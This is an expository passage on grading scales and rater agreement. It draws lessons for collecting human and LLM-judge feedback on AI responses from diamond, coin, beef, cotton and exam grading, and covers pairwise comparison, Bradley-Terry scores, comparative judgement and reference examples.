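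Using fewer grades would not have eliminated every disagreement between the firms. They graded a 1943 half dollar anywhere from 58 (slight wear) to 65. One firm gave a 1910 cent a 65, while six others thought somebody had cleaned or altered it. The test also can't show how consistent any one firm was, because the firms may have been applying different standards.

### GIA's return to broad grades

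GIA has tried both fine and broad grades on laboratory-grown diamonds, which are real diamonds made in a factory. When it began accepting them in 2006, it used broad terms. According to National Jeweler's *GIA Reverting to More General Terminology for Lab-Grown Diamonds* (2025), "colorless" covered grades D to F and "near colorless" covered G to I. Clarity, which depends on a stone's flaws, had four grades instead of the eleven for natural stones. Tom Moses, a GIA executive, said in 2016 that laboratory-grown diamonds would not have the same range of color and clarity as mined ones.

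In 2019 GIA began printing its full grading scales on reports for lab-grown diamonds, but only for reference. In August 2020 it started giving these stones the same specific grades as natural diamonds, citing their growing acceptance by consumers and the trade.

Moses was right about the range. Of the laboratory-grown stones GIA has received since 2022, 95% had a colour of D, E or F, and 98% had a clarity of VS1, the fifth-best grade, or higher. GIA announced in June 2025 that it would drop the fine grades because more than 95% of these diamonds fell into such a narrow range (GIA, 2025). It also wanted to help consumers see the difference between natural and manufactured stones, which is a reason to use different words but not to use fewer grades.

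Since 1 October 2025 GIA has sorted these stones into "Premium" and "Standard". GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025) sets out the criteria:

| Property | Premium | Minimum for Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | D | J |
| Clarity | VVS (very, very slightly included) | VS (very slightly included) |
| Polish | Excellent | Very Good |
| Symmetry | Excellent | Very Good, or Good for shapes other than round |
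| Cut (round stones only) | Excellent | Very Good |

A stone has to meet every Premium criterion to get that grade, and a stone that misses any minimum for Standard gets no assessment.

GIA's graders still have to make hard distinctions, D from E and VVS from VS, though they no longer have to separate E from F. The colour boundary between Premium and Standard falls between D and E, inside the narrow range that contains nearly all of the stones. Even a scale with two grades will produce many borderline cases if its boundary falls where most items cluster.

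The rival International Gemological Institute (IGI) kept the full scale. It argues that laboratory-grown diamonds have the same properties as natural ones, and that using one scale for both prevents confusion, as it did with cultured pearls, according to Art of Jewellery's *IGI Reaffirms Commitment to 4Cs Grading for all Diamonds* (2025). IGI has a commercial interest in this position, since loose laboratory-grown stones make up 54% of its business, as Rapaport's *IGI Reiterates Intention to Treat Lab-Grown the Same as Natural* reports. But the argument is reasonable, because a buyer choosing between a natural and a laboratory-grown diamond can compare their grades directly only if both reports use the same scale.

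### When nearly every response scores 4 or 5

Ratings of strong AI models crowd together in the same way. Suppose 60% of a model's responses score 5 out of 5, 35% score 4 and 5% score 3. Two responses picked at random will tie nearly half the time, compared with 20% if raters used all five scores equally. Tied responses don't produce a preference label. About four fifths of the remaining pairs match a 5 with a 4, so the training data depends mostly on how raters distinguish those two scores.

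The developer could merge 4 and 5 into a single "good" grade, much as GIA merged E to J. This is enough for checking whether responses are acceptable, but it is a poor choice for training, where the developer wants to know which of two good responses is better.

Another option is to add grades at the top of the scale, as coin graders did. It is better to define each new grade by something the rater can look for, because names like "excellent" and "outstanding" would be as hard to separate as "several" and "numerous" marks on a coin. For the tenant's question about the worn carpet, a 5 could mean that the answer is correct, a 6 that it also makes clear what the tenant should do next, and a 7 that it does both and has no sentence the tenant would skip. The developer can test the new boundaries with blind repeats. If raters given the same response twice move between 6 and 7 about as often as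 chance would predict, the developer should merge those grades again. A statistical test can also check whether the grades are in the right order.

Harder prompts can spread out the scores without any change to the scale. Similarly, Rhead and colleagues note that the width of an exam grade in marks depends largely on how well the questions separate students of different ability, and much less on the number of grades. But harder prompts may not resemble what most users ask, and raters may make bigger errors when they judge the answers. The developer can limit the first problem by keeping some ordinary prompts in every batch.

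Finally, raters can look at two responses together and choose the better one, which avoids grade boundaries altogether.

For training, I would try direct comparisons and harder prompts before adding grades, because neither requires raters to memorise fine definitions. IGI's argument for a single scale also applies to AI, because a developer who changes the scale can't compare a new model's scores with last year's unless raters rescore some of the old responses.

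### Scores out of 5, 10 or 100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges (language models that grade responses) score the same 150 items on three common scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from judging how similar two sentences are to rating chatbot answers. The students used one scale per round, in random order. All the figures below are intraclass correlations.

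| Scale | Reliability of the students' average | Reliability of the LLM judges' average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

People and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the scale carefully. But the study provides little evidence about the right number of grades, because raters could use fractions on every scale and so make equally fine distinctions on all of them. For example, a student who wanted to enter 74 out of 100 could enter 3.7 out of 5.

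The case for 0–5 has other weaknesses. The scale gave the best agreement on four of the six benchmarks, but not on MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions are the closest to ordinary chatbot use. Agreement on MT-Bench was 0.570 for 0–10, 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. With only 25 items per benchmark, any of these differences could be due to chance.

Much of the weakness of the 0–10 scale came from the six male students. The reliability of their average rating was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two, while the women's stayed between 0.920 and 0.933 on all three. One or two men using the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused the drop.

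The students' reliability of about 0.95 is for the average of twelve people's scores. The standard formula for estimating a single rater's reliability from that of an average gives about 0.65 for one student on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100. A developer who pays for one score per response should expect reliability closer to these single-rater figures.

Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even after conversion to a common range. Li and colleagues measured how closely each LLM judge's scores agreed across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was about 0.95 for judgements of toxicity and moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where the weakest model's was 0.48.

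### One overall score, separate scores or a checklist

With an overall score, the rater decides how much each quality matters. A coin's single grade covers its marks, lustre and general appeal, so two coins graded 64 can look quite different. ANACS used to grade each side of a coin separately, with results such as MS-65/MS-63. It planned to give a single grade to the coins it sealed in holders, under a scheme the ANA approved in 1988.

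Agreement on overall scores for AI responses can be low, as it was among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who had no definition of quality to work from.

Separate scores for attributes such as accuracy and tone show what a rater liked or disliked, but they don't always improve agreement. Qiu and colleagues' study of similarity is the fairest test, because the same raters judged the same pairs for every score. They agreed better on form than on overall similarity, but no better on meaning. Separating the two attributes therefore showed that raters disagreed more about meaning than form, but it didn't help them agree on meaning.

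Checklists usually produce higher agreement, partly because a yes/no question has only one boundary. Suppose the raters in the first table, with their typical error of 5 points, only had to say whether each response was above or below 50. They would agree on 94% of an evenly spread set of responses without judging any better than before.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, tested an LLM judge on yes/no and graded questions, using 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. Its yes/no verdicts on factual accuracy matched the labels 87% of the time. Its graded scores for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity matched exactly just 38% to 58% of the time, though 85% to 93% were within one step. Measured by kappa, however, agreement was higher for naturalness (0.72) than for factual accuracy (0.64). Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats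 on these results, since there was only one yes/no question and the kappas used different weights. Human raters may also behave differently from the model.

The wording of a yes/no question matters as well, because a vague question can still lead judges to disagree when the only answers are yes and no. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges check reports by AI research tools against 931 yes/no criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that involved critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or about depth.

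A developer also has to decide how to combine the answers. If a response must meet every criterion, as a Premium diamond must, a single rater error can fail a good response. Suppose there are five criteria and raters judge each one correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, a response that meets all five will pass only 77% of the time. If the developer instead counts how many criteria a response meets, each error matters less, but the developer then has to decide how many criteria for tone can make up for a false statement.

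A scale that graders easily agree on can also be less valid. Examiners mark long answers less consistently than short factual ones, but Rhead and colleagues point out that exams include both kinds of question for the sake of validity. A checklist for AI responses might similarly leave out qualities that are hard to put into a yes/no question.

Raters should probably give both an overall judgement and a short checklist of things they can verify, such as whether the response avoids false statements and follows every instruction. The two can disagree, as when the rater of the two carpet answers preferred the one with fewer ticks. A developer who collects both can count how often raters prefer the response with fewer ticks, and read those cases to find what the checklist missed.

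## Scoring one response or comparing two

Comparing two responses avoids grade boundaries and removes the effect of severity, a rater's consistent tendency to score the same items lower than other raters do. Suppose the short answer about the worn carpet deserves 4.0 and the long one 3.5. A strict rater takes a point off everything, and a lenient rater adds half a point. If the strict rater scores the short answer and the lenient rater scores the long one, the short answer gets 3.0 and the long one 4.0, so the worse answer scores higher. If either rater scores both, the short answer leads by half a point.

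In general, a rater's score is the response's quality, minus the rater's severity, plus some random error. When one rater judges both responses, the severity cancels:

(quality of A − severity + error on A) − (quality of B − severity + error on B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + (error on A − error on B)

When the same person scores both responses, their severity cancels out of the gap between the scores, even if they don't see the responses side by side. Random errors remain. If they are independent and equally large, the gap has a typical error about 1.4 times that of a single score. Differences in taste also remain, because a rater who values brevity will still rank the two responses differently from one who values detail.

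### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward models predict a rater's choice with the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The first response's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters prefer A to B twice as often as they prefer B to A, A leads by ln 2, or 0.69. If they prefer B to C three times as often as the reverse, B leads by ln 3, or 1.10. A then leads C by 1.79, so the model predicts odds of six to one that a rater prefers A to C, although nobody has compared the two.

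Real comparisons are rarely this consistent. Suppose twelve raters judge every pair among three responses. They prefer A to B 8 times and B to C 9 times, which implies that A should beat C about 10 times, but it does so only 8 times. The usual method finds the scores at which each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, here 1.07 for A, 0.72 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Actual wins for the first response | Predicted wins |
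|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 of 12 | 7.0 |
| B against C | 9 of 12 | 8.1 |
| A against C | 8 of 12 | 8.9 |

The totals match (16 wins for A, 13 for B and 7 for C), though none of the individual pairs does.

Researchers who use this method on exam scripts estimate a separate score for each script, so each script must appear in many comparisons. A reward model instead calculates the score from the text of the response, so one label can improve its predictions for similar responses that no rater has seen. A developer can therefore manage with one or a few labels per pair.

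### What a comparison leaves out

A preference label doesn't show whether both responses are bad. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) therefore added the option "neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

A single choice also doesn't show how far apart the responses are. Many choices can, but only if raters sometimes disagree. If one response gets eight of twelve votes, the estimated gap is about 0.69 in log-odds, but if it gets all twelve, the gap could be any large value.

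Finally, comparisons provide no fixed standard. Adding 10 to all three scores in the example above would leave every prediction unchanged. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, and these were meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Their model trained on helpfulness scores kept roughly to the raters' scale, from 0 for "not helpful" to 4 for "perfectly helpful". A developer could use the second model to reject every response that scored below 3, but could use the first only to pick the best of, say, ten responses, without knowing whether it was good enough.

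The same problem affects measurements over time. A model's responses will win exactly half of all comparisons with each other, however much the model improves, so raters have to compare new responses with old ones to detect progress.

### Exam scripts in pairs

Education researchers call the method comparative judgement, and they have tried it as a replacement for marking. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays. Comparing every possible pair would have taken 158,766 judgements. The graders made 3,519, so each essay was compared about twelve times. The median judgement took 133 seconds. Whitehouse and Pollitt report a reliability of 0.97.

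This figure is the "scale separation reliability", the share of the variation in the estimated scores that doesn't come from estimation error:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

The essay scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81, which gives a reliability of (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6 = 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt contrast this with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar question. The contrast isn't fair, because the 0.97 comes from combining a dozen comparisons per essay, while the 0.59 comes from one examiner's marks.

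The way the software chose pairs probably also inflated the 0.97. After a random first round, it matched essays with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and later it matched essays with similar estimated scores. This "adaptive" pairing is meant to save work, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure, producing values above 0.8 even from random data. Suppose graders choose winners by tossing coins. After a few rounds, some essays have won every time by luck. The software then compares them mostly with other lucky essays, and they win about half of those comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same result for equally good essays, so their scores stay high. The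 scores of lucky and unlucky essays end up far apart, and the reliability formula treats that spread as a real difference in quality.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real graders and English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when graders compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

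The geography study provides a similar hint, since its scores correlated only 0.63 with the essays' original marks. Two imperfect measures of the same quality should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.59 for the marks and 0.97 for the comparisons, the expected correlation is 0.76. If the reliability of the comparisons is 0.70 instead, the expected correlation is 0.64, almost exactly what Whitehouse and Pollitt found. This is only suggestive, because the 0.59 comes from a different exam question.

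The developers of adaptive pairing accepted the criticism. Kimbell (2021), whose project had produced the method, describes in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* a trial in which two panels ranked the same essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two panels' results correlated at only 0.64. The original software looked for pairs in which one item was a two-to-one favourite. The proposed remedy was to widen the gap to odds of at least about 4.5 to 1 and to run at least 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley told Kimbell that these settings were sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth using at all, since random pairing is safe and only a bit slower.

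### How many comparisons are enough

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) looked at 49 assessments and concluded that each script needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about a quarter of them from outside education. The median scale separation reliability was 0.91. When they split the graders randomly into two groups and correlated the groups' scores, the median correlation was 0.79. This correlation is somewhat too low, because each group made only half of the comparisons, but it is much easier to interpret than scale separation reliability. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as items, so that each item appears in twenty, and aiming for a scale separation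 reliability of at least 0.8.

Three of their datasets fell below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, ordinary people were comparing food (coffee, ice cream and pizza), and they probably disagreed because they had different tastes. Preferences between AI responses may sometimes also depend more on taste than on a shared standard, and then more labels won't produce a clear ranking. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that scale separation reliability can be too high when graders have different ideas of quality. For AI feedback, splitting the raters into two groups is the safer check.

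### Do people judge better when they compare?

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, by Benton and Gallacher, tested whether seeing two essays together improves judgement. One group of examiners had compared 150 English essays in random pairs, and another group of 17 had marked all of them out of 40. Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison with an artificial one based on the marks. For example, if an examiner had compared essays 131 and 20, the winner of the artificial comparison was the essay to which a particular marker had given the higher mark. They then checked how well each set of scores predicted the students' other results in English.

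| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with coursework marks | Correlation with English literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two marks | 14 minutes | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| About 13 real comparisons | 23 minutes | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| About 13 artificial comparisons | 94 minutes | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones did. Comparison therefore beat single marking because it combined many judgements and removed differences in examiners' severity, and examiners didn't judge any better when they saw two essays together. Adjusting single marks for each examiner's severity closed up to half of the gap. Marking every essay twice was a more efficient use of time than comparison.

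The time advantage is uncertain because software timed the comparisons, while the marking times are rough estimates from a questionnaire. But unlike the 17 markers, the examiners who made the comparisons had marked this exam paper before, which should have favoured comparison.

### When scores and preferences disagree

In AI feedback, the two formats can give quite different results. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from early 2023. Raters scored single responses from 1 to 7. In a separate task, raters chose the better of two responses or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues then turned the scores into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons for 500 pairs.

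Scoring and comparing gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, with one format giving a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats favoured opposite responses in 14% of pairs. Agreement was still poor, at 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from random matching. GPT-3.5 did the same tasks on 42,000 pairs and was inconsistent on 58% of them.

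Some of this inconsistency probably comes from ordinary disagreement between raters rather than the change of format, because different people seem to have done the scoring and the comparing. When four raters compared the same pairs, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half a match. The inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality, where careless errors matter most.

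Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human raters judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the raters compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's 39.2%, and random picks 33.9%. When they scored each response separately, the gain over random picks was 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model.

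Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours models trained in the same format. The evidence is weak for one of the two formats, where a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. But the clear lead in the other format did disappear in this one, so a developer who reports an improvement should say which format the raters used.

### Both formats from the same raters

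Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, had raters score both responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and then compare them. Raters had six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could also choose "neither response is valid". Three to five people judged most pairs.

Here the two formats agreed much more closely than in the 2023 study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But the raters had just scored both responses, and someone who has given one a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the second. Averaging over several raters also removed some of the noise.

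When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the averaged preferences still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing responses picks up finer differences. But forced choices could produce much of this effect by chance. The averages used the three most similar labels for each pair. If three indifferent raters each pick "slightly better" for a random side, all three will agree a quarter of the time. With four raters, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will.

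The raters' weighted kappa was 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped pairs where those labels still differed widely or averaged close to zero. As with the computer science students' labels, removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so 0.49 is a better guide to the agreement a buyer of labels will get.

They then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known answers:

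| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons ignoring strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Scores and comparisons worked about equally well once training accounted for how strong each preference was. Using both worked best, by less than a point. Wang and colleagues also tried converting scores into preferences instead of collecting preferences directly, but this did comparatively poorly in early experiments.

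### "Slightly better" and ties

Developers don't always use the preference-strength labels they pay for. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's raters for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but Meta merged the top two in training and discarded the rest.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using preference strength. The first requires a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger, so that training keeps pushing strongly until the chosen response leads by 1, 2 or 3 points. When they trained on comparisons alone, this did no better than ignoring strength. The second multiplies each comparison's effect on training by 1, 2 or 3, so one "much better" rating counts as if three raters had made the same choice. This method produced the higher scores in the table. It also makes sense if slight preferences are less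 stable, as they seemed to be among the ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs again three days later.

Strength labels partly bring back the problem that comparison was supposed to solve. A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two responses, but one rater may say "much better" where another says "slightly better", and the multiplier then gives the first rater more influence on the model.

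Liu and colleagues propose defining "slightly better" for raters to mean that 75% of people would prefer the response. The developer can then train the reward model to predict 75% for that label and 50% for a tie. A prediction of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the two responses' scores. The researchers found that training on finer labels produced better reward models, and that including some ties, which the usual method discards, also helped.

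Defining a rating as the share of people who would prefer one response is precise, but that share doesn't measure how much better the response is. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone would choose the one without it, though it is only slightly better. Raters would also have to guess what other people want instead of reporting what they want themselves.

Whether to offer a tie option depends partly on how many people judge each pair. Wang and colleagues left it out to make raters look harder for small differences. When several people judge a pair, forced guesses tend to cancel out, but with one rater per pair, a guess goes into training as a full preference, so a tie option is safer. The option should distinguish "both good" from "both bad", because a developer would respond to them differently.

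### Choosing a format

Comparisons suit training, where the developer mainly needs to know which response to encourage. The developer should also record how strongly raters prefer one response, and show the two in random order in case position affects their choice. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have produced the second response more often.

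Scores suit any decision that needs a fixed standard, such as removing bad examples from training data or checking whether this year's model is better than last year's. They are less useful for telling apart strong responses that all score near the top of the scale. If a developer plans to turn scores into preferences, the same rater should score every response to a prompt, so that the rater's severity affects them all equally.

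Collecting both a score and a comparison takes little extra time, because raters spend most of their time reading. Benton and Gallacher's examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays totaling about 1,000 words, which is close to normal reading speed. The developer could have some raters score first and others compare first, to see how much the first answer influences the second.

It is less work for raters to compare the two responses and then answer one yes/no question about the one they prefer, such as whether it is good enough to send to the tenant. If the answer is no, the other response is presumably not good enough either, but an ordinary preference label would have recorded the pair as a success.

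## Reference examples that fix what each grade means

Having raters compare two responses removes differences in how severely they grade, but it provides no fixed standard. A reference example, which is an item with an agreed grade, can provide one. Raters still compare two items, but the reference example stays the same for every rater and every week.

Written definitions alone can't fix what each grade means, because raters may disagree about where "helpful" ends and "very helpful" begins, just as coin graders may with "several" and "numerous" marks. In the earlier example with five grades of 20 points each, two raters with the same boundaries gave the same grade 72% of the time. If one of them sets every boundary 8 points higher, they agree only 56% of the time. A longer definition helps a little, but raters can also disagree about each new word, such as "thorough" or "mostly". It works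 better to show both raters a response and tell them it is the weakest one that still gets a 5.

Examples at the boundaries could at best bring these two raters' agreement back up to 72%. The remaining disagreement comes from errors in judging quality, which examples don't necessarily reduce.

### Master stones

GIA grades colour by comparing each diamond with master stones, which are real diamonds of known colour. King and colleagues write that untrained people often see no difference between the masters for E, F and G.

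Masters should differ in colour and in as little else as possible. GIA accepts only round brilliants, the most common cut, and only if they have good proportions, no flaws visible to the naked eye and no brown or grey tinge. Stones in the same set must weigh within a tenth of a carat of each other. From E to J, a master can't fluoresce (glow under ultraviolet light). From K down, GIA allows faint fluorescence, because stones without any are hard to find in those grades and the glow affects their apparent colour less. Several graders assess each candidate independently, with support from an instrument.

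Even then, a master marks its grade only approximately. At best, skilled graders can repeat their own colour judgements to within slightly less than a fifth of a grade, and GIA accepts a stone as a master if its colour is within that tolerance of GIA's own master. A client's certified L master could therefore get a K if the client submitted it for an ordinary report.

Each master has the least colour allowed in its grade. A diamond is a G if it has at least as much colour as the G master but less than the H master. D needs no master, because any diamond with less colour than the E master is a D. A G master from the middle of the range would show what a typical G looks like, but graders would have to guess where G ends.

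To grade a diamond for colour, the grader wipes it clean and lays it with its flat top facing down, because reflections make the colour hard to judge through the top. Ten master stones, graded E to N, stand in a row in a white tray, with E on the left. The grader moves the diamond along the row from the colourless end until it is a grade or two past where it seems to belong, then works back one master at a time until the diamond has more colour than the master on its left and less than the one on its right. If those two masters are G and H, the diamond is a G. The grader never needs an exact match, and King and colleagues say most people find it easier to place a colour between two others than to match it.

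A diamond very close in colour to a master can look darker than the master when placed on one side of it and lighter when placed on the other, partly because people's two eyes see colour slightly differently. Graders therefore check both sides. If the diamond looks slightly darker on one side and lighter by the same amount on the other, they treat it as equal to the master.

### Why the light matters as much as the stones

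Master stones are of little use if graders view them under different conditions. In 1894, diamond dealers in New York judged colour by daylight from windows that faced yellow buildings. Some said they could no longer sell diamonds from their offices, and the dealers offered to pay to repaint the buildings.

GIA's graders use a viewing box with grey walls and fluorescent lamps that imitate daylight. The lamps hang 20 to 25 cm above the stones, because closer lamps make a yellow diamond with strong blue fluorescence look less yellow. GIA replaces the lamps after about 1,800 hours, though they last about 5,000. Graders work for about an hour, then rest their eyes for at least an hour.

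The row of masters can distort what graders see. In the late 1990s GIA lined up yellow colour chips from pale to dark and secretly included two identical ones side by side. Graders saw the one next to the darker chips as paler than its twin. GIA now uses a longer tray so graders can leave more space between the masters. It also keeps the masters in view throughout a session, because people remember subtle colours poorly.

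The masters also need regular cleaning, so GIA boils them in sulphuric acid every two to four weeks. Some clients have sent back sets they had not boiled for a long time, with stones whose appearance had shifted by as much as four grades. Dirt makes a master look darker, so new diamonds look better beside it and get grades that are too high.

GIA says that when diamonds it graded in the 1970s come back for a new report, the vast majority get the same grade, but it doesn't give a figure. The masters aren't the only reason for this consistency, because since 2001 most grades have combined human judgement with a colour-measuring instrument.

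### Photographs of marbled beef

USDA's *United States Standards for Grades of Carcass Beef* (2017) shows how poorly words alone can define a grade. From least to most, the seven degrees of marbling in the grade descriptions are "practically devoid", "traces", "slight", "small", "modest", "moderate" and "slightly abundant". Few people would guess that "small" means more fat than "slight", but beef from young cattle needs at least "small" marbling for Choice and at least "slightly abundant" for Prime.

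Beef graders use photographs to judge the degree of marbling. USDA's *Official Marbling Photographs* (2024) describes a set of six, each showing the least marbling that qualifies for its degree. Graders must have the set at hand whenever they grade and must protect it from heat, moisture and sunlight. USDA reprints the photographs before they become badly worn or faded. Graders also look at them every day before starting work, according to The Cattle Site's *USDA brings technology to beef grading* (2023).

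Photographs are easier to distribute than diamonds, but USDA's became outdated as beef changed. In late 2023, Bucky Gwartney, a marketing specialist at USDA, said that the photographs were more than 40 years old and that none existed for the two highest degrees of marbling, "abundant" and "very abundant". Cattle had rarely been bred to produce that much marbling when USDA made the set. The American Meat Science Association's *New Prime Marbling Cards for Beef Quality Grading* (2024) reports that the first images of both degrees came out in May 2024.

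Graders could identify Prime beef just as easily without the missing photographs, because a carcass only has to pass the lower limit of "slightly abundant". The photographs mattered to people who wanted to distinguish between very good carcasses, which are now more common. Prime's share of graded carcasses rose from 6.2% in 2017 to 12.2% in 2025 (Wallace, 2026, *USDA reviews beef grades, rescinds Biden-era rules*). The American Wagyu Association, whose breed is known for heavy marbling, has asked for extra degrees within Prime. USDA is accepting comments until 7 December (USDA, 2026). Gwartney argued against new degrees in 2023 and preferred to measure the fat with instruments.

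### Cotton in boxes

USDA defines many grades of cotton by physical samples. In its *Universal Upland Color and Leaf Grade Cotton Standards*, the grade Middling covers any colour "within the range represented by a set of samples" in a particular container that USDA keeps. Fifteen colour grades have physical samples, and the other ten are defined in words by their relation to those samples. Middling Light Spotted, for example, lies between Middling and Middling Spotted. A developer could similarly save work by choosing examples only for grades 1, 3 and 5 and defining 2 and 4 as whatever falls between them, but raters would then have to decide for themselves where the in-between grades start.

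A box of cotton shows the variation within a grade, whereas a master stone marks the grade's boundary. A box suits cotton because cotton varies in several ways at once, so no single tuft could show every kind of acceptable Middling.

USDA sells copies of the samples to anyone who grades cotton by eye. Under the eCFR's *Practical forms of cotton standards*, each copy normally expires after 12 months and comes with photographs of its contents on the day USDA certified it. Officials can inspect a copy later and cancel it if the cotton no longer represents the standard. Copies need replacing each year because cotton changes colour with age and repeated handling wears out the samples, according to a USDA presentation on cotton classification.

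The industry helps check the copies. CCGGA's *2026 American Pima Grade Standards Guide Box Review and Standards Matching* (2026) describes the process for Pima, a type of cotton with its own grades. Growers and other representatives approve six guide boxes, then match all the others to them. The *Universal Cotton Standards Matching Meeting* (2023) describes a review in Memphis, where representatives of American growers, merchants and manufacturers and of foreign cotton associations approved 1,500 boxes of upland cotton. Having buyers and sellers approve the same boxes makes it harder for either side to dispute the standard later.

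USDA keeps the original samples sealed in secure storage. Each international standards conference also prepares two reserve sets and puts one of them in a bank vault in Memphis. The next conference opens that set first. If the cotton has changed substantially, the delegates use the other reserve set.

These precautions prevent errors from building up. Suppose USDA copied each year's boxes from the previous year's, and each copy was typically off by a tenth of a grade in a random direction. After 25 years, the typical error would be half a grade (0.1 × √25). If every copy came from the same original, the typical error would stay at a tenth of a grade. But the original can age too, and the agenda for the June 2024 conference (USDA, 2024) included choosing refreshed samples to replace the originals from 1986.

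### Benchmark scripts

Exam boards have to choose new examples for every exam because the questions change. Before the main marking starts, senior examiners read a sample of students' answers, pick some that illustrate the mark scheme and agree on a mark for each one. Examiners then study these benchmark scripts and notes on why each answer earned its mark. Awkward answers, such as one that makes a valid point in words the mark scheme doesn't include, are especially useful.

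Most raters of AI responses can't have examples this specific. Thousands of students answer the same exam question, so a few example scripts can guide the marking of all their answers. A rater may see a new prompt every few minutes, and has to apply an example about a worn carpet to a response about a tax form. The reason for each grade therefore matters more than it does for diamonds, where graders only have to match the colour.

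### Examples for LLM judges

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how example scripts affect the marks language models give essays. Five experienced people had marked 60 scripts out of 100, each containing five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Yeadon and colleagues ranked the scripts by average mark and took those at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles as examples. Five language models then marked the other 55 scripts with and without the examples. The table compares the models' average mark with the human average.

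| What the models received | Average error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Essays only | 13.4 marks | 0.09 |
| Essays and written guidance | 12.9 marks | −0.04 |
| Essays, guidance and five scored scripts | 3.2 marks | 0.03 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the models put the scripts in the same order as the human markers did, and 0 means no relationship. The written guidance barely reduced the error. The examples cut it by three quarters, but the models still ranked the scripts no better than chance.

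The models mostly learned from the examples what a typical mark looks like. Their average mark was 52 without the examples and 64 with them, compared with the human markers' 66. The models' marks also varied less than the human marks. Based on the spread of the human marks and how closely the markers agreed, a judge who gave every script 66 without reading it would have been off by an estimated 2.3 marks on average. A low average error is therefore no evidence that the models could tell good essays from bad ones.

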